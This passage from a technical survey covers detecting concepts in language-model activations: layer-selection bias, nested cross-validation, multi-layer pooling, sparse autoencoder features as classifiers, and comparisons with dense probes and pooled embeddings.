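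As a check, Agarwal compared the results at different layers of the same model and found rank correlations between 0.961 and 0.990 over all combinations of concept and pooling rule. These figures overstate how stable the order of the rules is, because some concepts score above 0.90 with every rule and others stay near chance. Those differences between concepts would produce a high correlation even if the order of the rules changed within each concept.

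The intraclass correlation, a separate measure of agreement between layers, averaged 0.86 to 0.92 for the three models. For the concepts of causation and contrast, it fell as low as 0.34 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 on Gemma 2 9B. Agarwal attributes this to detection of both concepts being close to chance, which leaves no stable ranking to find.

### The cost of searching

Searching over layers makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose that L layers are equally good, with a true AUROC of μ, and that each validation result has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ. The highest result is then on average

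μ + σc_L

where c_L is the expected maximum of L draws from a standard normal distribution. For 30 layers c_L is 2.04, so an error of 0.02 makes the best-looking layer appear about 0.04 too good. An error of this size is realistic. It is roughly what a validation set of 200 positive and 200 negative texts gives at an AUROC of 0.85.

| Combinations tried | c_L | Excess with σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
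| 3 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.028 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.041 |
| 240 (30 layers, 8 rules) | 2.80 | 0.056 |

All the layers in this example are equally good, so choosing any of them does no harm. But the chosen layer's validation score is too high, which misleads anyone who believes it or compares it with the score of a method that had only one layer to use. A false gain of 0.04 is more than twice the difference in average AUROC between PoolBench's best pooling rule and its last-token rule. When layers differ in quality, noise can also lead to choosing a worse one.

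Real layers do not have independent errors. All of them process the same validation texts, and each layer's activations are those of the previous layer plus an update. If an ambiguous text gets a misleading score at layer 20, it will probably get one at layer 21 too. Suppose that the errors of any two layers have a correlation of ρ. Each error then consists of a part that all layers share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every layer together, so it cannot affect which one wins. Only the layer's own part, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), creates the bias:

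excess = σ√(1 − ρ) × c_L

With ρ = 0.9, the excess for 30 layers falls from 0.041 to 0.013. The error shared across layers remains, so the selected layer's score is less biased but still uncertain.

The published comparisons mostly avoid this problem. Goldberg and colleagues choose layers on validation data and report F1 on separate test data. McKenzie and colleagues choose theirs on synthetic texts and test on other datasets. Agarwal's 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.01, which implies a standard error of about 0.005, so with three candidate layers the excess is at most about 0.004.

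### Validating layer, rule and threshold together

A fair estimate of the final error requires data that was not used to choose the layer, aggregation rule or threshold. The best quantile for the threshold varies with depth. In Goldberg and colleagues' text data, the share of in-concept tokens that should exceed the threshold was smallest in early layers and rose towards 10% in later ones. A quantile tuned at one layer therefore can't simply be reused at another.

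With plenty of labelled texts, separate training, validation and test sets are enough. With fewer, *nested cross-validation* uses each text for both selection and testing, but never in the same round:

1. Divide the texts into five outer folds. Keep passages from the same document, and rewritten versions of the same text, in one fold.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the other four into five inner folds.
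3. For every combination of layer and rule, train a probe on four inner folds and score the fifth. Repeat until every inner fold has been scored.
4. Choose the combination with the best result on these held-out scores, and use the same scores to set its threshold.
5. Retrain that combination on all the inner folds, apply it with its threshold to the outer fold, and record the errors.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds and average the errors.
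7. Run steps 2 to 4 on the whole dataset to choose the final layer, rule and threshold, then retrain the probe on all the texts.

The average in step 6 estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including its tendency to choose a layer that scored well by chance. The five rounds may choose five different layers. If those layers have similar errors, they probably belong to a range of layers that perform about equally well, and one near the middle of that range is a reasonable choice.

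For 30 layers and eight rules, step 3 requires 5 × 5 × 240 = 6,000 small probes. The language model needs to process each text only once, because its activations don't change. The measure in step 4 should match the detector's purpose. For example, if false alarms must stay below 1%, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is a better measure than AUROC.

The retrained probe in step 5 is trained on more data than the inner probes, so its scores may be on a slightly different scale. Calibrating on a separate set of texts avoids this mismatch, and a conformal guarantee requires such a set. The calibration texts also must not be used to choose the layer. With only 30 positive texts, each outer fold contains six positives, so a fixed or shared layer is probably safer than any search.

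### Combining layers

A detector can also read several layers at once. How much this helps depends on how similar the layers' errors are. Suppose five layers give equally good sample scores. Averaging the scores reduces the noise by only 4% if the correlation between the layers' noise is 0.9, and by 23% if it is 0.5. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so combining them adds little, while distant layers can add more if the concept is readable at both.

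*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* trains a detector to combine all the layers. The detector first reduces the token activations at each layer to one vector, then combines these layer vectors into a single vector and scores it with a linear classifier. Both steps use the same kind of mechanism, which can be direct pooling, which takes the mean or the coordinate-wise maximum; scoring attention, which gives each token or layer a learned weight; or self-attention, which mixes information across the tokens or layers before pooling them.

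The table shows F1 for detecting toxic or harmful prompts in two datasets, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix.

| Model | Training data | Test data | Direct pooling | Scoring attention | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 73.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 77.4% | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 73.2% | 80.9% | 83.8% |
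| Llama 3.2 3B | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 82.8% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 53.3% | 64.8% | 72.9% |

Self-attention scored highest in every row. On WildGuardMix it nearly matched WildGuard, a separate safety model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 88.9%. On ToxicChat, which neither was trained on, self-attention scored slightly higher than WildGuard (72.9% against 70.8%).

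On WildGuardMix, direct pooling had access to every layer but did slightly worse (82.8%) than MULI (83.8%), which uses only the same model's output scores for the first token of its reply. The gains in the table could have several causes, because the mechanism changes for both tokens and layers at once. The probes also differ in size. On Llama, the self-attention probe has about 35 million trainable parameters, compared with 100,000 for scoring attention. Running the same self-attention probe on only the best layer would show how much the other layers contribute.

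Scoring attention can't select a single layer even if one is clearly best. It limits each layer's score to between −1 and 1 before the softmax, so no layer can have more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, and the detector also uses the starting vectors, so each of the 29 inputs can receive at most 7.4 / (7.4 + 28), or 21%, of the weight.

Learning the layer weights avoids choosing a layer by hand, but it still requires separate test data. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* tried about 100 configurations per dataset on validation data. A detector that uses all the layers must wait for the model to finish processing the prompt, whereas a probe at layer 31 of 80 can give its result less than halfway through.

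*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) combines layers mainly to make a classifier's decisions easier to inspect. The method attaches a small module to each of several selected layers. The module converts every token's activation into a short list of concept scores, and learned gates suppress some of them. The method then pools the remaining scores over the tokens, and the final classifier uses the pooled scores from all the selected layers. A user can therefore see which learned concepts support a decision and in which layers.

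This design lowers accuracy on some tasks. For toxicity, its results stayed close to those of ModernBERT, a text classifier without the concept modules. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with emotions, it had a lower macro-F1 than the ordinary classifier RoBERTa, largely because of rare emotions. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. A version built on a frozen model already trained on the task closed much of the gap.

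To test whether the classifier uses the concept scores, Ranjbar and colleagues removed the scores that most supported a prediction and compared the effect with that of removing the same number at random. The targeted removals had a larger effect, which suggests that the classifier relies on these scores. This result doesn't show that each score corresponds to a concept a person would recognise. Training uses only the task's labels, and a language model then proposes names for the concepts from typical phrases and examples.

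## Using sparse autoencoder features as detectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Like the concepts in Ranjbar and colleagues' adapters, these features are named only after training, but unlike the adapters, an SAE trains without labels. Public SAEs have between 16,000 and a million features for a single layer, so one of them may already detect anger or legal claims. The task is then to find the right feature rather than to fit a concept vector.

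### From feature activity to a decision

For each feature j, an SAE has a direction wⱼ and a constant bⱼ. The activity of the feature on token i is

fᵢⱼ = A(zᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)

where the function A sets low values to zero. A feature *fires* on a token if its activity there is above zero. Three versions of A are common. ReLU sets only negative values to zero. JumpReLU also removes positive values below a cutoff that each feature learns in training, and leaves higher values unchanged. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can fall silent just because other features are stronger.

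A detector built on these activities works in four steps:

1. Run the language model on the text and encode every token's activation with an SAE trained on that layer.
2. Choose one feature or a set of features.
3. Aggregate each feature over the tokens, for example by its maximum, mⱼ = maxᵢ fᵢⱼ.
4. Compare mⱼ with a threshold t. With several features, first combine them into one score, such as Σⱼ cⱼmⱼ + b with trained weights cⱼ.

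SAEs take a lot of compute to train, so the layer is usually one that already has a published SAE. Goldberg and colleagues could choose the best layer for their other concept vectors, but for text they had only SAEs at 81% of Gemma's depth. The format of the text matters too. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary study from Anthropic, found that detection was worse unless the language model, the SAE and the classifier were all trained on texts that marked the human's and the assistant's turns in the same way.

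With one feature, max aggregation and either ReLU or JumpReLU, the detector is a concept vector with a cutoff. If one text has a higher feature score than another, it also has a higher maximum zᵢ · wⱼ, so the SAE cannot separate any pair of texts that wⱼ alone would not separate. A TopK SAE sometimes can, because its score also depends on how strong the other features are. With all three activation functions, the vector is trained to help reconstruct activations, not to recognise the concept as a probe's vector is.

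### Choosing the feature

The easiest way to choose a feature is by its written label. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, gives each one a short description. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a language model usually writes such descriptions by reading texts on which the feature is highly active and texts on which it is not, then naming what the first group has in common. Someone who wants to detect legal claims can search the descriptions without labelling any texts.

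Feature descriptions can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the best single feature for each of many classification tasks. For a task about Italy, one feature reached an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

If we have labelled texts, we can instead compute each feature's AUROC on them and keep the feature with the highest, whatever its description. This finds the Italy feature, but it also finds features that only happen to correlate with the labels. On three tasks that sort news articles into categories, the best feature had an AUROC between 0.988 and 0.991, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to the length of the text. The chosen feature may also indicate the concept by being inactive.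 The best feature for recognising male historical figures fires on references to women, and its AUROC of 0.892 comes from counting activity as evidence against the concept.

The third approach trains a classifier on many features. Kantamneni and colleagues first rank features by the difference between their average activity on positive and negative texts, then fit a logistic regression to the top 16 or 128. An L1 penalty on the total size of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero, so the classifier uses few enough features for a person to read. A single feature seldom captures everything an SAE represents about a concept, and on almost every task, performance rose as the number of features grew from 1 to 512.

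Written labels can also be used to check features chosen with data. Kantamneni and colleagues picked eight features for each of three tasks, then had one language model describe them and another, OpenAI's o1, rank the descriptions by relevance. They tested the classifiers on altered texts, such as French translations of English ones. On two tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, recognising politicians, the classifier needed all eight. The ranking was also sometimes wrong. For texts that mention a living room, o1 ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last, but it did slightly better on the French texts (0.648) than the living-room feature (0.640).

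### Combining evidence from different tokens

Coordinate-wise max pooling of SAE features takes each feature's maximum over the text and gives one vector (m₁, m₂, …). Suppose one feature fires on dangerous pathogens and another on turning a substance into an aerosol. The table gives their activities in three invented texts.

| Text | Pathogen feature | Aerosol feature | Pooled vector |
|---|---|---|---|
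| A request to spread a virus through the air | 6 at token 12 | 5 at token 40 | (6, 5) |
| A history of two epidemics | 6 at token 8, 5 at token 90 | silent | (6, 0) |
| A leaflet on flu, followed by advice on spray paint | 6 at token 5 | 5 at token 200 | (6, 5) |

Suppose a classifier adds the two pooled values and flags a text if the total is at least 8. It flags the first text but not the second. If it instead added the two activations on each token and then took the maximum over tokens, both texts would score 6, because no token in the first text activates both features. Pooling first lets the classifier combine evidence from tokens 12 and 40 even if the model doesn't combine it at one position.

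The third text has the same pooled vector as the first, so the classifier flags it too. The vector shows that both features fired somewhere in the text, but not whether the text linked the aerosol to the pathogen.

Bricken and colleagues estimate that max aggregation gives a classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as the last token does. The extra features provide more evidence, but a classifier trained on a small dataset can also learn more coincidental patterns from them. More features fire at least once in longer texts, so a weight fitted on short prompts may contribute too often on long ones.

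### Whether firing means presence

The usual objection to a threshold of zero, which counts the concept as present whenever the feature fires, is that weak activity often doesn't fit the feature's label. The way labels are written makes this likely. A language model writes the label from texts on which the feature is highly active, so the label describes strong firing, and nobody has checked it against the far more numerous tokens on which the feature is barely active.

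A result from Bricken and colleagues seems to contradict this. They trained decision trees to recognise prompts about biological weapons. A decision tree classifies a prompt through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold selected in training. In the small tree they show, the thresholds were all close to zero, so each test effectively checked whether the feature had fired at all. The tree's three features responded to mentions of dangerous pathogens, ways of making something into an aerosol, and ways of keeping a pathogen viable.

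Weak activation of a feature can be useful evidence of a concept without being enough to show that the concept is present. Suppose that a feature fires weakly in 20% of texts with the concept and 1% of texts without it. If half of all texts contain the concept, about 95% of the texts with weak firing contain it. If one text in 1,000 contains the concept, only about 2% of the texts with weak firing contain it. A threshold near zero can therefore be right for a decision tree trained on data with many harmful prompts, but the same threshold would produce mostly false alarms on ordinary traffic, where such prompts are rare.

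The tree also tests several features, so one feature can confirm a weak signal from another, which a single-feature detector can't do. If two features each fire by mistake in 5% of harmless texts, and do so independently, both fire by mistake in only 0.25%.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence for low thresholds in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They sum each feature's activity over all tokens and *binarise* the sum, setting it to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues list sentences on which a Gemma Scope feature reaches values between 14 and 23. If that scale is typical, a sum above 1 shows little more than that the feature fired. Classifiers using these binary values still beat both of Gallifant and colleagues' baselines.

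Kantamneni and colleagues, however, found that binarising with the same cutoff lowered performance, so firing strength did carry information on their tasks. They applied the cutoff to each feature's maximum rather than its sum, so the two experiments are not exactly comparable. For a detector with one feature, it seems safest to choose t using sample scores, like any other threshold.

### Split features and missed cases

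A silent feature is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. One reason is *feature splitting*: a larger SAE may divide a concept among several narrower features, so that one fires on open rage, another on irritation in customer complaints and a third on quarrels in fiction. Each can be accurate when it fires and still miss most angry texts. Taking the highest activity over all three,

G = maxᵢ maxⱼ fᵢⱼ

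recovers the missed texts, but the false alarms of the three features add up, and somebody must first find all of them.

For example, the living-room feature had an AUROC above 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. A better threshold would not help, because a text that mentions a living room in French gets the same score of zero as a text that doesn't mention one.

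*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for legal claims and a narrow one for claims of negligence. Training penalises the number or total activity of active features, so the SAE can reduce the penalty by representing a negligence claim with the narrow feature alone. The general feature then appears to detect legal claims but misses those about negligence. Peng and colleagues name absorption among the problems that newer SAE designs try to reduce.

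Newer SAE designs have so far brought little measurable benefit for detection. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The size of the SAE also made little difference, but SAEs that allowed more features to be active on each token did better.

### One feature against a fitted direction

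AXBENCH, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests single features on 500 concepts. The concepts are the written labels of Gemma Scope features, so one detector, called SAE, uses the feature whose label supplied the concept. Another, SAE-A, uses the feature with the highest AUROC on the concept's 144 training texts, regardless of its label. The supervised methods fit a new direction to the same texts. One of them, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it.

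*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) added a method that builds a dictionary by clustering. The method goes through a stream of activations and assigns each one to the nearest existing example, or makes it a new example if none is close enough. Each region has an average direction, and a token's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and that direction. Rumbelow chose one region per concept using the same rule as SAE-A.

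The table gives AUROC for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It also gives the average over four layers in two models when Wu and colleagues report that average.

| Method | Use of the concept's labelled texts | Layer 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Fits a direction | 0.965 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Fits a direction | 0.946 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Fits a direction | 0.946 | 0.940 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | Chooses a region | 0.937 | – |
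| Bag of words | Fits word weights | 0.931 | 0.914 |
| Asking GPT-4o mini | None | 0.921 | 0.929 |
| SAE-A | Chooses a feature | 0.911 | 0.917 |
| SAE | None | 0.755 | 0.695 |

Using labelled texts to choose the feature raises the first SAE detector's average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, within 0.025 of difference in means. The original low score therefore reflects the written labels at least as much as the SAE. If a label misdescribes its feature, AXBENCH generates test texts for the wrong concept, and the feature is unlikely to detect them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels favour concepts visible in single tokens, and attribute part of the poor result to the labels. For Gemma 2 2B they also applied SAEs trained on the base model to its instruction-tuned version, but this mismatch can't explain the even lower scores on the 9B model.

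The labelled training texts may give the other methods an unintended advantage over the first SAE detector, which does not use them. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones, so a method that fits or chooses a direction on these texts can partly learn to distinguish the two models' writing. The hard negatives in the test set limit this advantage because GPT-4o mini wrote them too.

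Rumbelow's coarsest dictionary gives another reason for caution. It has only 226 regions, so more than half of the 500 concepts must share a region with another concept, yet it scored 0.889. Some AXBENCH concepts overlap in meaning, but this high score suggests that a direction can do well on the test without being specific to its concept.

Rumbelow presents 0.937 in her abstract as the best result among unsupervised methods. She built the dictionary without labels, from about a thousand times fewer tokens than a comparable SAE needed, but she chose the region with the same labelled texts that a probe would use to fit its direction. The 0.937 is also the best of ten configurations, though four of the five dictionaries beat SAE-A when she scored tokens against each region's average. Scoring against the original example instead lowered the best dictionary's score to 0.832.

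As mentioned earlier, AXBENCH describes its aggregation rule inconsistently. Three passages specify the maximum: the definition of the task, the rule for choosing the SAE-A feature, and an appendix on two gradient-based methods. But the sentence that introduces the table of AUROCs specifies the mean. Rumbelow took the maximum and compared her results directly with the published ones. Most of the text supports her reading, but anyone who cites AXBENCH as evidence for max aggregation is relying on a point on which the paper contradicts itself.

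### Many features against dense probes

A *dense probe* is a classifier on the activation itself, in which nearly every number is nonzero. The first comparison of dense probes with classifiers on many SAE features favoured SAEs. Bricken and colleagues trained both kinds on synthetic prompts about biological weapons, using the middle layer of an 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE for Sonnet had a million features, and the training data for both SAEs included extra biology texts. The classifiers used either the values at the last token or the maximum of each feature or activation dimension over the prompt.

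Taking the maximum over the prompt allowed the features to beat raw activations on every synthetic dataset. On prompts written by people, the last token worked better than the maximum in the smaller model, and raw activations slightly outperformed features in Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues suspect that taking the maximum lets the classifier fit peculiarities of synthetic text, some of which they traced to misleading correlations. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary and recommend raw activations where performance matters most.

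Gallifant and colleagues tested SAE features on a wider range of tasks, including detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training, harmful prompts and toxic language. They used an early, a middle and a late layer from each of three versions of Gemma 2. For each text, they summed each feature's activations over all tokens, either using every feature or keeping only the 20 or 50 most active on each token. They then trained a logistic regression on these sums.

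Summing every feature across tokens and binarising the sums beat a word-count classifier and a probe on the last token's activation. Keeping 50 features per token without binarising sometimes did slightly better but took more computation. Middle layers usually worked best, and the two larger models had average F1 scores above 0.85.

The SAE classifiers in that comparison used every token, while the dense probe used only one, so their advantage could come from the extra tokens rather than the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this possibility.

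In their main experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues first removed the difference by giving both sides only the last token. They compared five kinds of classifier on raw activations with logistic regression on SAE features, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting grammatical errors and predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. Reporting whichever SAE classifier did best on the test data would have overstated the SAEs' performance. They therefore tested whether a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data would get a better test result by including SAE classifiers among those methods.

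With plenty of balanced training data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAEs also brought no average improvement with as few as two training texts or with positives making up only 5% of the data, although a few meaningful features might be expected to be easier to learn from than thousands of arbitrary dimensions. In direct comparisons, logistic regression on raw activations did better than SAE classifiers when some labels were wrong and on most of the eight test sets that differed from the training texts. The main results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B.

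Kantamneni and colleagues then ran the classifiers on all the tokens for 60 randomly selected tasks. The table shows how often an SAE classifier beat its dense competitors.

| SAE classifier | Dense competitors | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Last token or learned attention | 8.7% |

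These percentages correspond to one, nine and four tasks out of 46, so the calculation presumably left out some of the 60 tasks. The counts are small, but they fit the suspicion about Gallifant and colleagues' baseline. SAE classifiers looked much better when they read all the tokens, but more than half of that improvement disappeared once a dense probe could read them all too.

Kantamneni and colleagues also suggest why Anthropic's result was more favourable. Bricken and colleagues gave their dense classifier the maximum of each activation dimension over the whole prompt. Taking the maximum suits SAE features much better than raw dimensions. A feature is meant to represent one concept, so its maximum is the strongest occurrence of that concept, whereas a single activation dimension usually mixes many concepts and its maximum may come from any of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that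 the method worked poorly for raw dimensions. Learned attention avoids the problem because it scores whole activations against trained vectors.

Anthropic's result may also depend on the concept tested. Bricken and colleagues studied only one, using SAEs with extra training on the relevant field, and SAE classifiers performed best on a few of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks. If the SAEs have had no extra training relevant to the concept, the evidence favours a dense probe that reads all the tokens.

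### Why the share of tokens above the threshold barely matters

For most concept vectors, Goldberg and colleagues found that detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of in-concept token scores passed the threshold. The exception was SAE features, whose F1 stayed about the same whether a small or a large share passed, and the choice between maximum and mean made almost no difference. The table shows F1 for the best-performing feature for each concept. The first three datasets contain text and the others contain photographs.

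| Dataset | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.428 | 0.417 | 0.402 |
| El Capitan | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.427 |
| GoEmotions, with added neutral text | 0.389 | 0.386 | 0.091 |
| COCO | 0.578 | 0.579 | 0.309 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.479 | 0.485 | 0.321 |
| Pascal | 0.668 | 0.670 | 0.408 |

With linear probes on Llama 3.2 11B Vision, by contrast, the maximum beat the mean by 0.13 to 0.18 on the three text datasets.

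Goldberg and colleagues suggest, as one plausible explanation, that the sparsity penalty in SAE training suppresses weak activations and shrinks the rest. The strongest tokens would then stand out less from moderately active ones, and the evidence would be spread over more tokens. Whether this explanation applies depends on the penalty, because a penalty on the total size of the activations shrinks them, but a penalty on only the number of active features does not.

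The SAE sets weak scores to zero, which may explain the near-tie between maximum and mean more directly. Suppose that token scores in a text of 100 tokens vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the concept gives one token a score of 5. This raises the mean by 0.05, which is only half the mean's usual variation of 0.1. A JumpReLU with a cutoff of 3 keeps the concept token's score of 5 but sets nearly all the others to zero. The mean's usual variation falls to about 0.012, so the rise of 0.05 is now about four times as large as the noise. Taking the maximum instead of the mean then helps little, because the SAE has already removed most of the noise that makes the mean unreliable.

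The two rules flag the same texts if the best threshold lies just above zero. Activities are never negative, so the mean is above zero exactly when the maximum is.

Zeros could also explain why F1 hardly changes with the share of in-concept tokens that passes the threshold. If a feature fires on 8% of in-concept tokens, the thresholds that admit the top 10%, 20% and 50% of their scores are all zero, so a detector that requires a score above zero makes the same decisions at all three settings. Goldberg and colleagues tested neither explanation.

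An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens by design, so even its mean activation depends on the few tokens where it fires. The exception is therefore only weak evidence against Goldberg and colleagues' broader view, which is that a few high-scoring tokens carry most of the evidence for a concept.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that the experiments tested SAEs on the wrong task. In AXBENCH and in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, somebody names a concept and asks whether a text contains it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts to look for. A researcher may want to know which properties of a headline attract readers, or which themes distinguish the speeches of two parties in Congress. Researchers can't train a probe for such a question because they have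 no concept to label yet. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts, sometimes from vectors for whole chunks of text, and the researcher can test which of them predict the outcome.

They also offer a reason for the weak detection results. An SAE's features are computed from the activation, so they cannot contain more information about the concept than the activation does, and they will usually contain less because they reproduce it imperfectly. This loss makes a dense probe likely to perform better but doesn't guarantee it, because a linear probe uses only part of the information in an activation, and a nonlinear transformation such as an SAE could make the relevant part easier to read.

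To measure what the SAE loses, Bricken and colleagues took the *residual*, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Where features did worse than raw activations, adding a classifier's prediction from the residual closed the gap. Unexpectedly, the residual alone did about as well as the features or the full activation. They suggest this may be because the SAE underestimates the strength of its features, which would leave a trace of every feature in the residual.

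Kantamneni and colleagues are also more sceptical about discovery with SAEs, because simple methods found some of the same things. One SAE feature distinguished ChatGPT's texts from people's with an AUROC of 0.82. It fired mainly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. The researchers reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest.

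SAEs did better in another case. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature fired on sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which is labelled grammatical. An ordinary probe flagged that sentence too. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with the dataset's labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. Over all sentences, the feature and the probe agreed with the vote about equally often. Where the vote contradicted the dataset, the feature agreed with it considerably more often than the probe, which had been fitted to the faulty labels.

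Researchers can also use a feature to discover a concept and then train a dense probe to detect it. If the feature fires on unexpected passages, a researcher may find in them a concept worth monitoring. Once people have checked those passages, they can become the probe's first training examples. The researcher still has to look for positive examples elsewhere, since a probe trained only on passages where the feature fired would be trained without the cases the feature missed.

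## Token-level detectors compared with pooled embeddings

A dense probe that reads all the tokens can either score each token and aggregate the scores, or score a *pooled embedding*, a single vector that represents the whole text. Published comparisons seem to contradict each other. In one, taking the maximum beats every other method on every dataset. In another, a method called max pooling ranks 15th out of 19.

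### What a single vector can lose

BERT and similar models place a special *summary token* at the start of every text. These models read in both directions, so the summary token can collect information from every word. It is trained on a task about the whole text and may lose information that the task doesn't require. Models that read from left to right have no natural equivalent of this token.

The usual substitute is the last token's activation, which may lose information that doesn't help predict later tokens. At the end of an angry letter, for example, the sign-off "Kind regards" may matter more for that prediction than the anger expressed three paragraphs earlier.

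Averaging the activations over a text discards where the evidence is and dilutes anything that occurs in only a few tokens. If the score is linear, scoring the mean activation is the same as averaging the token scores.

Coordinate-wise max pooling mixes values from different tokens and discards evidence carried by negative values. Suppose a strongly negative value in one dimension indicates a threat. If one token has the value −5 in that dimension and all the others have 0, the pooled value is 0, the same as in a text without a threat.

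Purpose-built embedding models are language models with extra training that gives texts of related meaning similar vectors. This suits search, where a formal and a casual text on the same subject should often count as similar. As a result, the vectors may lose the difference in tone. Some embedding models accept an instruction along with the text, which lets the user specify the property that matters.

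Pooling can also come before a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Peng and colleagues mention SAEs whose input is a vector for a whole chunk of text. Suppose this vector is an average over 100 tokens, whose scores for some direction vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.1. A threat that adds 5 to the scores of two tokens raises the average by only one standard deviation, but an SAE applied to each token, with a threshold of 3, would detect it. A formal tone that adds 0.5 to every token's score would rarely push a token above 3, but it raises the average by five standard deviations. An SAE trained on averages is therefore better suited to learning features for style and subject than for isolated remarks.

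### Max aggregation against pooled vectors

Goldberg and colleagues compared max aggregation with five alternatives, using linear probes on Llama 3.2 11B Vision. The table shows F1 on their three text datasets, averaged over concepts, with common concepts weighted more heavily. The El Capitan texts are reviews of Apple software, with concepts such as downloads and mail.

| Method | PERSUADE | El Capitan | GoEmotions |
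|---|---|---|---|
| Max aggregation | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Summary token | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Mean aggregation | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Last token | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Random token | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Asking the model | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

Max aggregation scores 0.09 to 0.12 higher than the summary token, and their 95% confidence intervals (±0.02 to ±0.03) do not overlap. It also scores highest on all three photograph datasets. On COCO, for example, it scores 0.83, compared with 0.69 for asking the model and 0.67 for the mean. Among the pooled vectors, the summary token scores higher than the mean on text but lower on photographs.

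The last token does no better than a random one. Both may be close to useless despite a moderate F1, because a detector with a tuned threshold can reach that score by flagging nearly every text. This also explains how a random token can score higher on PERSUADE than asking the model directly, since the model's yes-or-no answer has no threshold to lower.

Three features of the comparison limit what it shows about pooled embeddings. First, the paper's main text doesn't specify which vector serves as Llama's summary token. It can't simply be the activation of a fixed opening token, because Llama processes text from left to right and that activation would contain no information about the text that follows, whereas the summary token beats a random token by at least 0.11. Second, as Goldberg and colleagues define the task, the same concept vector scores both the tokens and the summary token. Third,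 no alternative uses a direction fitted to its own pooled vectors, although changing a detector's rule without refitting its vector can considerably reduce its accuracy.

The alternatives also don't include a learned attention probe, which is the most important omission because such a probe can concentrate its weight on a few tokens where that helps and spread it out where it doesn't. McKenzie and colleagues had already found it among the best rules. The results therefore show that max aggregation beats equal weights and single positions on these datasets, but not that it beats learned weights.

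### Why a few tokens might carry the evidence

Goldberg and colleagues also derive a reason for high scores to separate from the rest as a text passes through the layers. They consider an attention head that looks for a concept and writes it back into the activations. The head changes token i's score from sᵢ to

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(γsᵢsⱼ) / Σₖ exp(γsᵢsₖ)

The constant γ measures how strongly the head uses the concept to choose tokens, and λ measures how strongly it writes the concept back. A token that already scores high gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so it receives a larger addition. The gap Δ between any two tokens grows to

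Δ′ = (1 + λγV)Δ

where V is the variance of the scores, weighted by attention and averaged over the range between the two tokens.

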